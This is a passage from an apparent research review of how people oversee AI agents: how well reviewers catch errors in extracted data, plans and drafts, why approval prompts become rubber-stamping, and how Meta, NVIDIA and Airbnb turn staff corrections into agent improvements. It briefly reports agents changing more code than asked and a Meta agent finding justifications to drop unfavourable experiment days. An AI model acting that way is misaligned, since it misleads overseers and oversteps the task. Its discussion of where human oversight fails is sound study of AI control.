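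People also tended to check what was easy to check, redoing the arithmetic and comparing screenshots with the text, and missed errors elsewhere in the process. Many of them redid the task themselves in the browser, so the two displays may have affected accuracy less than they would in an office, where a handler rarely has time to redo the agent's work.

### Extracted facts and drafts

In a systematic review, which pools the results of many medical studies, someone reads each study and copies its details into a form, much like filling in the facts table in a claim. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this within six reviews already under way. In one, versions of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other people did everything. The comparison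 covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people who judged disagreements did not know which method had produced each entry.

The checked AI extractions were 91.0% accurate and had major errors in 2.5% of items, compared with 89.0% and 2.7% for the human extractions. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team had trouble tracking time consistently. This study is the best evidence that a reviewed extraction can be as good as ordinary human work, and its reviewers were working on real projects. Judging errors was partly subjective, though. The accuracy and error figures also describe the finished data, so they don't show how many of the model's errors the reviewers caught.

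Most of the remaining errors were missing items. The AI-assisted method got 99.2% of its entries right but captured only 89.4% of what it should have. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to see because there is nothing on the screen to question. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly, and they wanted the display to show what it had looked for and failed to find. Required fields in a template would make at least some omissions visible.

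A 2.5% rate of major errors can also add up across fields. If each of ten fields in a facts table had that rate, and errors occurred independently, about 22% of tables would contain at least one major error.

For drafts, the nearest large body of evidence comes from doctors and nurses who answer patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of replies drafted by language models. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

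This suggests that clinicians weren't approving drafts automatically, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. Researchers often measured how much text the clinicians changed, and by that measure a friendlier opening counts for more than a corrected dose. To measure the share of errors caught, researchers need to know in advance which drafts are wrong, for example by planting the errors themselves, and then count how many of those drafts clinicians send uncorrected.

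### Plans

GitLab's advice to put the main checkpoint at the plan relies on people recognising bad plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The plans for three of the tasks were flawed. A quarter of the participants left both the plan and its execution to the agent. The others edited the plan, checked each action as the agent carried it out, or did both.

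One flawed plan for a currency exchange put two transactions into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent always left one transaction out. None of the people who could not edit this plan got a correct result. Yet only 11% of one group and 20% of the other said they did not trust the plan to produce a correct result. After the agent had carried out the plan, 48% and 44% said they did not trust the result.

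In this task, the flaw was much easier to see in the result than in the plan. This is a reason not to rely on plan review alone, but by the time reviewers see the result, the agent may have already moved the money.

Letting people edit the plans produced mixed results. The success rate for the currency exchange rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the average quality scores of the three plans that had been perfect fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. In an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when people had edited the plan first. This may be partly because people used the editing buttons most often to delete steps, and the scoring penalised missing details.

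The models of checking included a case in which reviewers spoil 2% of the correct work they see, but the alarm task suggests that the figure can be much higher. It probably depends on the reviewer's task. In the third Magentic-UI study, people could only accept or reject answers, and they rejected 2 of 48 right ones. He and colleagues let people rewrite plans in an unfamiliar format. A handler who edits the wording of a familiar letter would probably do less damage, but a company that lets reviewers edit freely should count both the good entries they break and the bad ones they fix.

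Checking each action helped in one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct it at that step, the success rate was 23%, compared with 6% when the agent worked alone. Over all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no human involvement and 56% when people were involved in both planning and execution, which is not a significant difference. Being involved in both also increased people's mental workload and did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent.

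People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones (a correlation of −0.195). This finding concerns experience with assistants in general rather than expertise in banking or travel, so it is weak evidence about specialists who review work in their own field. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A current model would probably avoid many of these errors, but its wrong plans might be even more convincing.

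### What one instruction adds to the finished work

A reviewer can catch an error without changing the outcome, because the agent might have corrected it later or might fail for another reason. *From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined this using real sessions in which people had guided an agent through coding and writing tasks. The researchers restarted the agent from two consecutive saved states, one just before a person's instruction and one after the agent had responded to it. The agent finished the task from each state without further help, and the researchers compared the two results.

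The 506 valid comparisons came from 85 sessions. Quality was higher from the later starting point in 49 comparisons, the same in 409 and lower in 48. Where quality was the same, starting later did not reliably leave the agent less work. It needed over 20% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in 112 cases and over 20% more in 128.

The study's design does not show that human guidance is useless. Between the two points, the agent also does its own work, which can go wrong even after a good instruction, and Wang, Su and colleagues say they have not isolated the instruction's effect. Quality meant passing a test or meeting a requirement, so an instruction that improved an answer that already passed would count as no change. The instructions were also of every kind, and many were not corrections. Still, a company that counts its reviewers' interventions and assumes each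 one improved the result is probably overestimating how much they help.

One set of experiments in the same paper, in which language models played both expert and ordinary users, hints at which instructions help. Agents completed 81.0% of multi-step computer tasks with expert-style guidance, compared with 70.7% with ordinary guidance. Expert-style guidance had no advantage in easier code repairs, where nearly all attempts succeeded anyway. Across the experiments, the simulated experts supplied new information about twice as often as the simulated ordinary users (15.7% against 7.6%). A handler who sends back a facts table would likewise do better to name the right document than to ask for another check.

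### Whether review turns into a formality

The clearest signs of the rubber-stamping that AWS warns about come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports help explain why some people give up on approving commands, but they can't be used to measure how often approval works.

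A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the work was good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. This matters for any company that wants to learn from its reviewers. If the insurer saved every approved facts table as an example of good work, it would also save those that handlers approved when they were tired.

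Inattention can't be the whole explanation, however. In the third Magentic-UI study, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. They spent about four minutes on the ones they accepted, nearly as long as on the ones they caught. Making reviewers more alert would help with such misses only if it also led them to look in a different place.

People who defend review usually propose better displays of evidence, planted test errors and fewer pauses. Better displays have been tested most directly. They saved reviewers some time, but the reviewers caught no more errors and were more confident in the ones they missed. The test covered one design with 12 people, so a different display could do better, such as one that shows the sources without the agent's own verdict on whether each entry is right.

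A company could at least measure its own catch rate by planting errors. It would put a facts table with a known mistake into a handler's queue, see whether the handler caught it, and remove it before any payment went out. The Magentic-UI and planning experiments did not test whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. Their participants knew they were in a study and had no established routine. The Magentic-UI sessions lasted an hour and the planning study was designed to take about 30 minutes, so neither could show what happens to attention over weeks of similar files. Participants also had little to lose. Those in the planning study earned £8.10 an hour plus five pence for each good plan or correct result, whereas a handler who approves a bad payment may have to explain it to a manager. That could make real reviewers more careful or lead them to reject more good work to be safe.

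Zhou and colleagues only partly tested the effect of fewer pauses. They measured the time saved, but not whether people caught more errors when they had fewer things to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one way to reduce pauses, which is to have people approve a plan instead of every step. This is risky because people may miss flaws in the plan, as in the currency exchange, where most people approved of a plan that could not work. Another way is to let people set standing rules for what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. But it tests whether they block actions the user never asked for, and a wrong date in a facts table would not break such a rule.

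## Surveys and workflow records of how companies use human review

Most teams with working agents say that people check the output, but few published workflow designs include a step that waits for someone's approval. Both can be true because "human review" can mean anything from an expert testing the agent before launch to a claims handler approving one payment. Records of real use show how often people approve, reject or interrupt an agent's work, but seldom whether the work was right.

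### What teams mean by human checking

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses through conferences, an online course and social media. Its main results cover 86 agents in production or in a pilot. One interviewed team had built an agent that helps clinicians prepare insurance claims.

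The paper reports that 74% of the agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Every question was optional, and only 31 teams answered this one, 23 of which used human evaluation. Teams could select several methods. Sixteen (52%) used a language model as a judge, 12 of them alongside human evaluation, and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. Teams were not asked which method mattered most, so their answers don't show that they relied primarily on human evaluation.

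The question was which methods gave the team confidence in the quality of its output. The human methods listed were expert review, manual citation checks, crowd ratings, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A team could have ticked one of these boxes if its experts tested the agent thoroughly and then let it run unattended. The 74% therefore combines evaluation during development with review during live runs.

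The interviews distinguish review during development from review during live runs. During development, experts write test questions and judge the answers. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. During live runs, a person is often the last check before anything happens. For example, one agent recommends how to deal with a fault in a computer system, and an engineer carries out the recommendation. For the burst pipe claim, review during development would mean testing the extraction stage on old claims before launch, while review during a live run would mean a handler checking this claim's facts table.

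All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human review. In two teams, including the insurance team, the judge scores its confidence in each response. Low-scoring cases go to experts, and people also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample matters a great deal to the insurance team, which otherwise learns of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

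The amount of human review an agent needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the second 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it was better at indicating which of its answers were wrong.

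Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of agents run for at most ten steps before they need user input, and 47% for at most four (60 teams answered). Prototypes and research systems tended to run for longer. But "user" meant any direct user of the agent, which was other software for 8% of the deployed systems, and "input" did not have to be a review. A chatbot that looks up an answer in three steps and then waits for the next question would be among the 47%. Most of these agents therefore worked in short stretches, which makes review easier, but these figures are not evidence that anyone reviewed each stretch.

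The sample probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and companies without a working agent had little to report. Pan and colleagues regard the results as a picture of leading practice in 2025 rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Why approval steps are rare in shared workflows

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a program in which users connect language models to email, databases and other services by drawing a diagram. Their software traced up to six steps from each language model to see whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, and what steps came in between.

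| Between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| Automatic logic only, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No control found | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Excluding the last two rows, where there was no action for a person to approve, the share of workflows with a human step is still only 3.9%. The software counted a human step only if it found a dedicated approval step or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words such as "review" or "manual" were not enough. But a workflow counted if any path through it included a person, even if another path bypassed that person.

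Many templates are tutorials or starting points, and a company that adopts one may add an approval step in its private copy. The agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, by contrast, had real users, and the people who chose to describe them may have been unusually careful. Tang and colleagues caution that their files show how people design workflows, not what happens when the workflows run.

The definitions of human review differ even more. One n8n template sorts incoming Gmail messages, writes replies and saves them as drafts. Someone still has to read and send each draft, so a team using it could reasonably report in a survey that people check the output. But the template's file contains no approval step, so it would not count among the 167. The file also doesn't record expert testing done before launch. External actions include adding a row to a spreadsheet, which few companies would want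 a person to approve each time. A company could therefore be among the 74% while its workflows are among the 97% without a human gate.

One of the templates with a human review step sends a model's text to a reviewer through Slack or email before publishing it, and passes it to a manager if nobody answers in time.

Another template handles invoices. A model extracts the vendor and the amounts from scanned text, and software then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the entry with existing records. If the match is ambiguous, a person decides in Slack whether to record the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it. The software doesn't compare the extracted values with the original invoice, so the wrong date of loss in the burst pipe claim would probably pass similar checks.

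### An agent with a checkpoint at every stage

Few companies have described a workflow in which a person reviews every stage. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, where an agent looks for improvements to the models that rank advertisements. An engineer normally takes days or weeks to test one idea on one model. A-MLE proposes ideas, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results and writes a proposal. After each stage, an engineer can let it continue, ask for changes or end the session.

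| Checkpoint | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|
| After the agent proposes ideas | Whether to approve one or substitute another |
| After it plans the experiments | Whether the set of experiments and the computing budget are right |
| After it runs them | Whether the results and the statistics are sound enough for a proposal |
| After it writes the proposal | What to revise before sending it to the company's standard review |

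The early checkpoints guard against wasted computing time, and the later ones protect the company from a bad change. Gao and colleagues say the checkpoints help catch invented code before training starts, but the agent writes the code and launches the training in a single stage, between the second and third checkpoints. In describing failures, they credit automatic checks with catching calls to functions that don't exist. If an engineer wants to read the code before it runs on expensive machines, the workflow needs another pause.

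The team tracks five kinds of measure:

- the number of ideas taken from start to finish per engineer-week, including those that end in a documented failure;
- the share of training runs that succeed without human help;
- the share of statistically significant proposals that pass human review without rework;
- the variety of techniques the agent tries;
- the quality of the resulting models in offline tests.

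The paper describes the results for the first three without giving figures. The agent completed "multiple times" as many iterations per engineer-week as the baseline, more of its training runs succeeded, and its proposals passed review at a "much higher rate". Reviewers praised the statistics, the documentation of negative results and the breakdown by segment. The paper does give figures for model quality, including a 2.56% relative reduction in error on one experimental model. It also reports that A-MLE scored 68% on a test of basic operations, compared with 16% for an agent that had general machine-learning tools but no knowledge of the company's systems.

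These results don't isolate the effect of the checkpoints, because Gao and colleagues did not run A-MLE without them. They also don't report how often engineers made changes at each checkpoint. The acceptance rate is hard to interpret too, because an engineer has approved the idea, the plan and the results before the proposal reaches review. A high rate could mean that the agent does good work, that the earlier checkpoints remove the bad work, or that reviewers like well-presented proposals.

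Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gain in speed to the agent's ability to move between phases without an engineer handing over the work. This explanation is consistent with having four review checkpoints only if each review is short, and they don't report how long the reviews take.

### What approval and rejection rates show

Coding agents produce the most detailed records of what people do when an agent asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

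A rejection rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If a share *e* of requests is bad, the catch rate is *d*, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good requests, then

rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If reviewers never reject a good request, a 3% rejection rate in the log could mean that 3% of the agent's requests are bad and reviewers catch them all, or that 30% are bad and reviewers catch one in ten. A company can tell which by having a second person carefully check 100 approved requests. That person would find no bad ones in the first case and about 28 in the second.

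Other records suggest that many users pay little attention to permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Some of these users may have been working where a mistake could do little harm. Anthropic published the figures when it announced a new default that relies on an automatic classifier, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval.

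The 39% figure for plans shows that users engage with them more, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail. They may also trust a flawed one, as most participants did in the currency exchange experiment.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and Blockchain News reported a share of over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. One explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something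 looks wrong. A company that counted only approvals would miss this kind of review. The groups may also differ in other ways, since people who dislike the tool are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Frequent intervention does not prove that review is effective. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, whether they shared the coding with the agent or left all of it to the agent. Yet code that the agent wrote alone introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for code written together. Users who left all the coding to the agent may have objected to problems they could see, such as a missing feature, rather than to security weaknesses.

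Developers' accounts fit that explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). People can notice such problems while the agent works, but they are less likely to notice a wrong value inside a sensible process, such as the date in the burst pipe claim. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with hidden defects in code, found that even revealing evidence did not guarantee successful oversight.

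Of the same developers, 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. In a smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Respondents' most common worry, which 13 mentioned, was subtle bugs that pass review. These answers support having fewer, better-placed checkpoints, but they are preferences and don't show that such checkpoints catch more errors.

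Outside software development, most of the evidence is what companies and advisers say about their own practice. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that Cognizant, a technology services company, requires a person to sign off on transactions that its internal agents initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. As Cognizant's trust in the agents grows, it is moving towards reviewing the transactions that the system flags. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in the article, argues that a named person needs the authority to stop the process without being penalised. A reviewer who is penalised for delays will tend to approve, and the approval rate will rise without any improvement in the work.

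Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling them to override the output and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A postponement that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

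### From judgments to changes

A company may not know what to change even when reviewers judge the work carefully. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in organisations ranging from tiny firms to large corporations. Seventeen described difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements. That count does not measure what share of their findings went unused. Many of the products were chat, search or summarising tools, which may have had fewer stages than an agent's workflow.

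One cause is that the judgments are vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, its assigned persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Similarly, a participant who worked on legal research said that it was impossible to tell from a thumbs-down which of several possible failures had occurred. Some teams had added a menu of reasons so that reviewers could identify the failure.

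The other cause is that a wrong answer may come from the instructions, the model, the document search or a combination of them, and the team may need a separate set of tests to find out which. Organisational problems make this worse. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 on groundedness, a measure of how closely its answers follow the source documents. The best answer was that they would monitor the trend. Another participant described evaluations that arrived so late that the team launched the product with known faults, and nobody later paid to fix them.

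A correction at an intermediate checkpoint avoids some of this because it identifies the stage that went wrong. But an edit that changes 4 March to 26 February doesn't show whether the agent never opened the plumber's report, misread it, or followed an instruction that didn't distinguish between the two dates. Each cause requires a different change, and someone has to investigate and have the authority to make it.

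The company also has to keep the result where others can find it. Only six of the 19 interviewees described documenting their evaluation methods for reuse, and one said that "people are not used to documenting things". Some teams had found ways to act on their judgments. One participant listed the outcomes the team wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken and where to start.

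## Deployment reports of corrections turned into retrieval sources and procedures

Some companies have published accounts of how they use staff corrections to make lasting changes to an agent. Meta published the most detailed account in September 2026, about an agent that helps specialists with compliance assessments. NVIDIA and Airbnb reported in October 2025 that they had retrained assistants on employee feedback, and a network of accounting firms has since used accountants' edits to improve an agent that prepares tax returns. All four reports describe improvements, but they mostly compare the agent before and after the changes, so other factors could explain the results.

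### Knowledge files and recipes at Meta

In compliance work, similar questions can come up in hundreds of product reviews, and one assessment can take an expert days. Experts also keep much of their reasoning in their heads. Meta therefore runs a long process in advance that reads the organisation's documents and condenses them into more than 200 knowledge files. There are four kinds:

- Position files state how the organisation has decided to interpret a question, and where that interpretation stops applying.
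- Vocabulary files define each term in one place.
- Routing indexes match the features of a case to the files and procedures that apply to it.
- Gateway files set a test that a case must pass before the agent may use a specialised area of knowledge.

Many agents find documents by searching for similar wording, so two descriptions of the same problem can bring up different files. A routing index is more predictable. An insurer could use one to specify that every water damage claim brings up the company's definition of "date of loss", and anyone could check afterwards that it did. Meta still uses ordinary search for material that few cases need, such as product specifications and records of past decisions.

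Every file also lists the files it depends on and the files that depend on it. If the insurer changed its definition of the date of loss, it could see which other files to recheck.

Meta keeps the procedures, which it calls recipes, separate from the knowledge files, so a recipe contains no facts about the domain. It specifies what the agent should examine first, which files to load at each step, how to decide, and what a complete analysis contains. The agent uses a top-level recipe to examine the case and choose which other recipes to run. An early version of the agent had all its instructions in one file and loaded its sources by search. Dividing the work into recipes cut the number of tokens per turn by around 80%. This is the only precise performance figure in Meta's account.

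This separation helps the company decide where a correction belongs. A new position needs a new knowledge file and an entry in a routing index, while a flaw in the method needs a change to a recipe.

Experts can confirm, correct or redirect the agent's reasoning at checkpoints during the analysis. The agent also escalates to an expert when the inputs are incomplete or the evidence supports more than one defensible reading, and the expert's choice determines how the analysis continues. Both checkpoints and escalations produce material for later improvements.

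### From a correction to an approved edit

Meta first tried to sort corrections by how the expert phrased them. The system recorded a knowledge gap if the expert supplied information, and a problem with the procedure if the expert redirected the agent. This failed because when an expert corrects a conclusion, either problem may be the cause of the error.

The current system collects every substantive comment the expert made, along with a list of the files the agent loaded and how it used them. It then reads those files to check whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from them. If so, it attributes the error to the procedure, and if not, to missing knowledge. If the experts themselves disagree about the answer, the system refers the question to people for discussion.

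Once the system identifies a cause, several agents work out the smallest edit that would fix it. They check for conflicts with existing positions, duplicated material, broken references between files and gaps in the tests. Another agent then reviews the edit without seeing the reasons for it, looking for contradictions and unusual cases that the edit would break. Meta argues that this reviewer cannot inherit the blind spots of the agents that wrote the edit. That seems too strong, because agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes even when they share no conversation.

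An ordinary program also checks the structure of the files. It rejects files that are too long, references to missing files, duplicate identifiers and circular dependencies. It gives the same result every time, but it can't check whether a statement in a file is true.

The edit then goes through a replay test, in which the agent works on the original case again without being told that it is a test. A separate judge compares the new output with the expert's original feedback. The judge is not told what changed, to avoid biasing it towards the edit. If the output is still wrong, the system drafts a new edit.

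In the regression tests that follow, the agent answers a set of benchmark questions in parallel sessions. When a question could have more than one acceptable answer, a language model marks the agent's answer as a pass or a fail against set criteria. If performance drops, the system redrafts the edit using a description of what got worse. A human expert reviews any edit that passes. Once the expert approves it, the original case and its correct answer join the regression suite, so every later edit has to pass that case too.

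The correction is the weakest point in this sequence. The replay test compares the agent's output with what the expert said, so it cannot detect the expert's mistakes. Suppose a claims handler fixed the burst pipe claim and gave "use the earliest date in the file" as the reason. The agent would produce 26 February, pass the replay test and add a case to the suite. The mistake would appear only when a claim mentioned an older leak.

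The person who approves the edit might think of such a claim, but Meta says an expert can review each edit in 30 seconds. That is probably too little time to think of the files in which the edit would give the wrong answer.

Repeated attempts can also allow a useless edit to pass the replay test, because an agent's output varies from one run to the next. If each useless edit had a 20% chance of passing by luck, at least one of five would pass 67% of the time. The insurer could reduce this risk by replaying the case several times for each edit.

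### The cause test and the burst pipe

Meta's test gives different answers for the same wrong date, depending on what the insurer finds in its own guidance.

| What the insurer finds | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A file defines the date of loss as the day the damage happened. The agent loaded it but copied the date from the call note. | The procedure failed | Tell the extraction stage to take the date from the account of the incident |
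| No file distinguishes the date of loss from the reporting date. | Knowledge was missing | Add the definition and an index entry that brings it up |
| Handlers disagree about which date counts, as they might for a leak that started weeks before anyone noticed it. | The experts disagree | Have the claims managers settle the question before anyone edits a file |

Meta applies the test to its knowledge files, so the equivalent for the insurer is to ask whether its guidance explained what a date of loss is. If "the materials" also included documents like the plumber's report, which gave the right date, every misread document would count as a failure of procedure.

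A fourth possibility is that the definition existed but the agent never loaded it. Under Meta's test, this would count as a fault in the procedure because the answer was in the materials, but the fault might be in a routing index, which belongs with the knowledge files. Checking the list of loaded files would show that the definition was missing from it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in another Meta agent, which retrieves and diagnoses the results of experiments on the company's products. That agent gets an error message when it makes a malformed request to a tool, but nothing signals that it has failed to load an instruction.

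The agent might also have loaded both the definition and the right procedure and still copied the wrong date, in which case rewriting the procedure may achieve little. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which draws on hundreds of runs by IBM's CUGA agent and another agent, found that failures rarely came from gaps in knowledge. In one example, the model knew how a tool worked but mishandled results that spanned several pages. If office agents fail in the same way, most corrections will become changes to procedures, and their value will depend on whether the agent follows written guidance. Benchmark tests examine this more directly.

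Adding material can also make an agent worse. Daley and colleagues restricted their agent's knowledge base to documents that experts had vetted, because the company's wider documentation contained outdated and contradictory statements. They report that the agent's answers improved but give no figures. The experts also supply test questions with correct answers, which the team runs every day to check whether a change has broken anything. The tests use simulated tools so that changes in live data don't affect the results.

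The same team found a reason not to save every user instruction. Some users asked the agent to find a justification for removing an unfavourable day from their results, and in a number of sessions it did. The team now audits finished sessions for such requests. An insurer that learned from every redirection would have a similar problem with a handler under pressure to reject claims.

### What Meta's results leave out

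Meta reports that after three rounds of development over six weeks, experts rated the agent's output useful almost all the time, whereas early versions had often needed substantial rework. Assessments took minutes instead of days, and the system quickly produced tested edits that had previously taken whole rounds of engineering work. Meta also reports "zero regressions".

The account gives no accuracy figures, comparison group or number of cases. An expert can find an assessment useful because it gathers the right documents, even if one of its conclusions is wrong. It is also unclear whether the minutes include the time experts spend at checkpoints. The change from frequent rework to useful output suggests that the agent improved, but the results don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the knowledge files, the recipes or ordinary engineering.

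The system rejects any edit that fails the regression tests, so "zero regressions" is true by definition for the edits that reach the knowledge files. If an edit damaged a kind of case that the test suite doesn't contain, the tests would not detect it.

Suppose the insurer's new instruction about dates makes the agent mishandle 1% of claims, those under liability policies where the reporting date is what matters. A test suite of 50 randomly chosen claims would have a 61% chance of containing none of the affected claims, and a suite of 300 would have a 5% chance. But a suite built up from past failures is not a random sample, and it may contain no liability claims at all because the agent used to get them right.

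### Retraining on employees' feedback at NVIDIA

A company can also use corrections to retrain a model by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this with NVInfo, an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. About 800 people used it each week and asked around 2,000 questions. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, such as one for holidays or one for company policies. Another step rephrases the question as search terms, and later steps find documents and write the answer.

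In three months, the team collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings, or about one rating for every 21 questions at 2,000 questions a week. The team then looked for the causes of the complaints.

| Cause | Complaints | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong component | 26 | 5.25% | A question about vacation days in Canada went to the holiday calendar |
| Bad rephrasing | about 16 | 3.2% | A question about payday in the Netherlands became a search for US paydays |
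| Anything else | 453 | 91.5% | |

The 3.2% figure for rephrasing is an estimate from a manual review of 250 complaints. The reviewers found ten bad rephrasings, which would be 4%. With either figure, routing and rephrasing errors together account for fewer than one complaint in ten, so fixing both completely would have left most of the complaints in place. Shukla and colleagues call them the two major failure modes and also acknowledge that the search, ranking and writing stages need more work.

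The team replaced a large model (70 billion weights) with a smaller retrained one (8 billion) in both steps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Router accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Router response time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rephrasing accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing response time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

Retraining made the router faster and cheaper to run, but no more accurate. The accuracy figure may mean less than it seems to, though. Before removing duplicates, the team had 729 original routing examples and 32 corrected ones. The 729 appear to be the answers that users had liked, since the numbers match. If the team counted the old router as right on all 729 and wrong on the 32, its accuracy would be 95.8% by construction, and the new router's score would mainly measure how well it reproduces the old one's choices.

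For rephrasing, the team had only ten corrections. They chose four and had a language model generate 5,000 artificial examples in the same style, keeping 500 for testing. The gain of 3.7 percentage points amounts to 18 or 19 of those test questions. The training and test questions came from the same generator, so the retrained model may do less well on questions employees really ask. In a later version of the paper, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2026) expect that any new data source would need its own artificial examples.

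The team shows that the assistant can now answer the question about Canada and another it had failed, but doesn't report whether the rate of complaints fell. Before the changes, a language model rated the assistant's answers overall at an average of 4.2 out of 5 for correctness, but the paper doesn't report a comparable score after them.

None of these changes added or corrected a document. Better search terms can improve what the assistant retrieves, but the lesson about payday in the Netherlands is now in the model's weights, where nobody can read it or remove it separately. An insurer that wrote the lesson about dates into a procedure could find and edit that sentence when its policies changed. Retraining makes more sense for a behavior that has to work across thousands of wordings, which would take too many written instructions to cover.

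### Corrections during live customer support at Airbnb

Airbnb asked employees for more detail than a thumbs-down. In the pilot that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe, 40 support employees in the United States answered customers by message, with several hours allowed for a reply. For each case, the system suggested two responses, and the employee recorded:

- which response was better, and by how much;
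- whether they used it, and why;
- whether the documents behind it were relevant;
- what knowledge was missing.

The employees annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 per person per day. The median times for the four steps add up to just under six minutes per case. The average times add up to nearly 16 minutes, though interruptions probably inflate them. Zhao and colleagues say that the employees handled about as many customers as coworkers who did no annotation.

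Human experts and a language model then compared the annotations with what the employee had told the customer. This caught contradictions, such as when an employee marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant but then advised the customer to cancel under it. The company used the remaining annotations to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write responses. The new process cut the time for an update from three months to weeks.

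This study has a better comparison than the others because the team tested the original system, a version retrained on ordinary offline annotations, and a version retrained on live annotations.

| | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the relevant documents among the first 75 found | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
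| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person would cite (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correct responses | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

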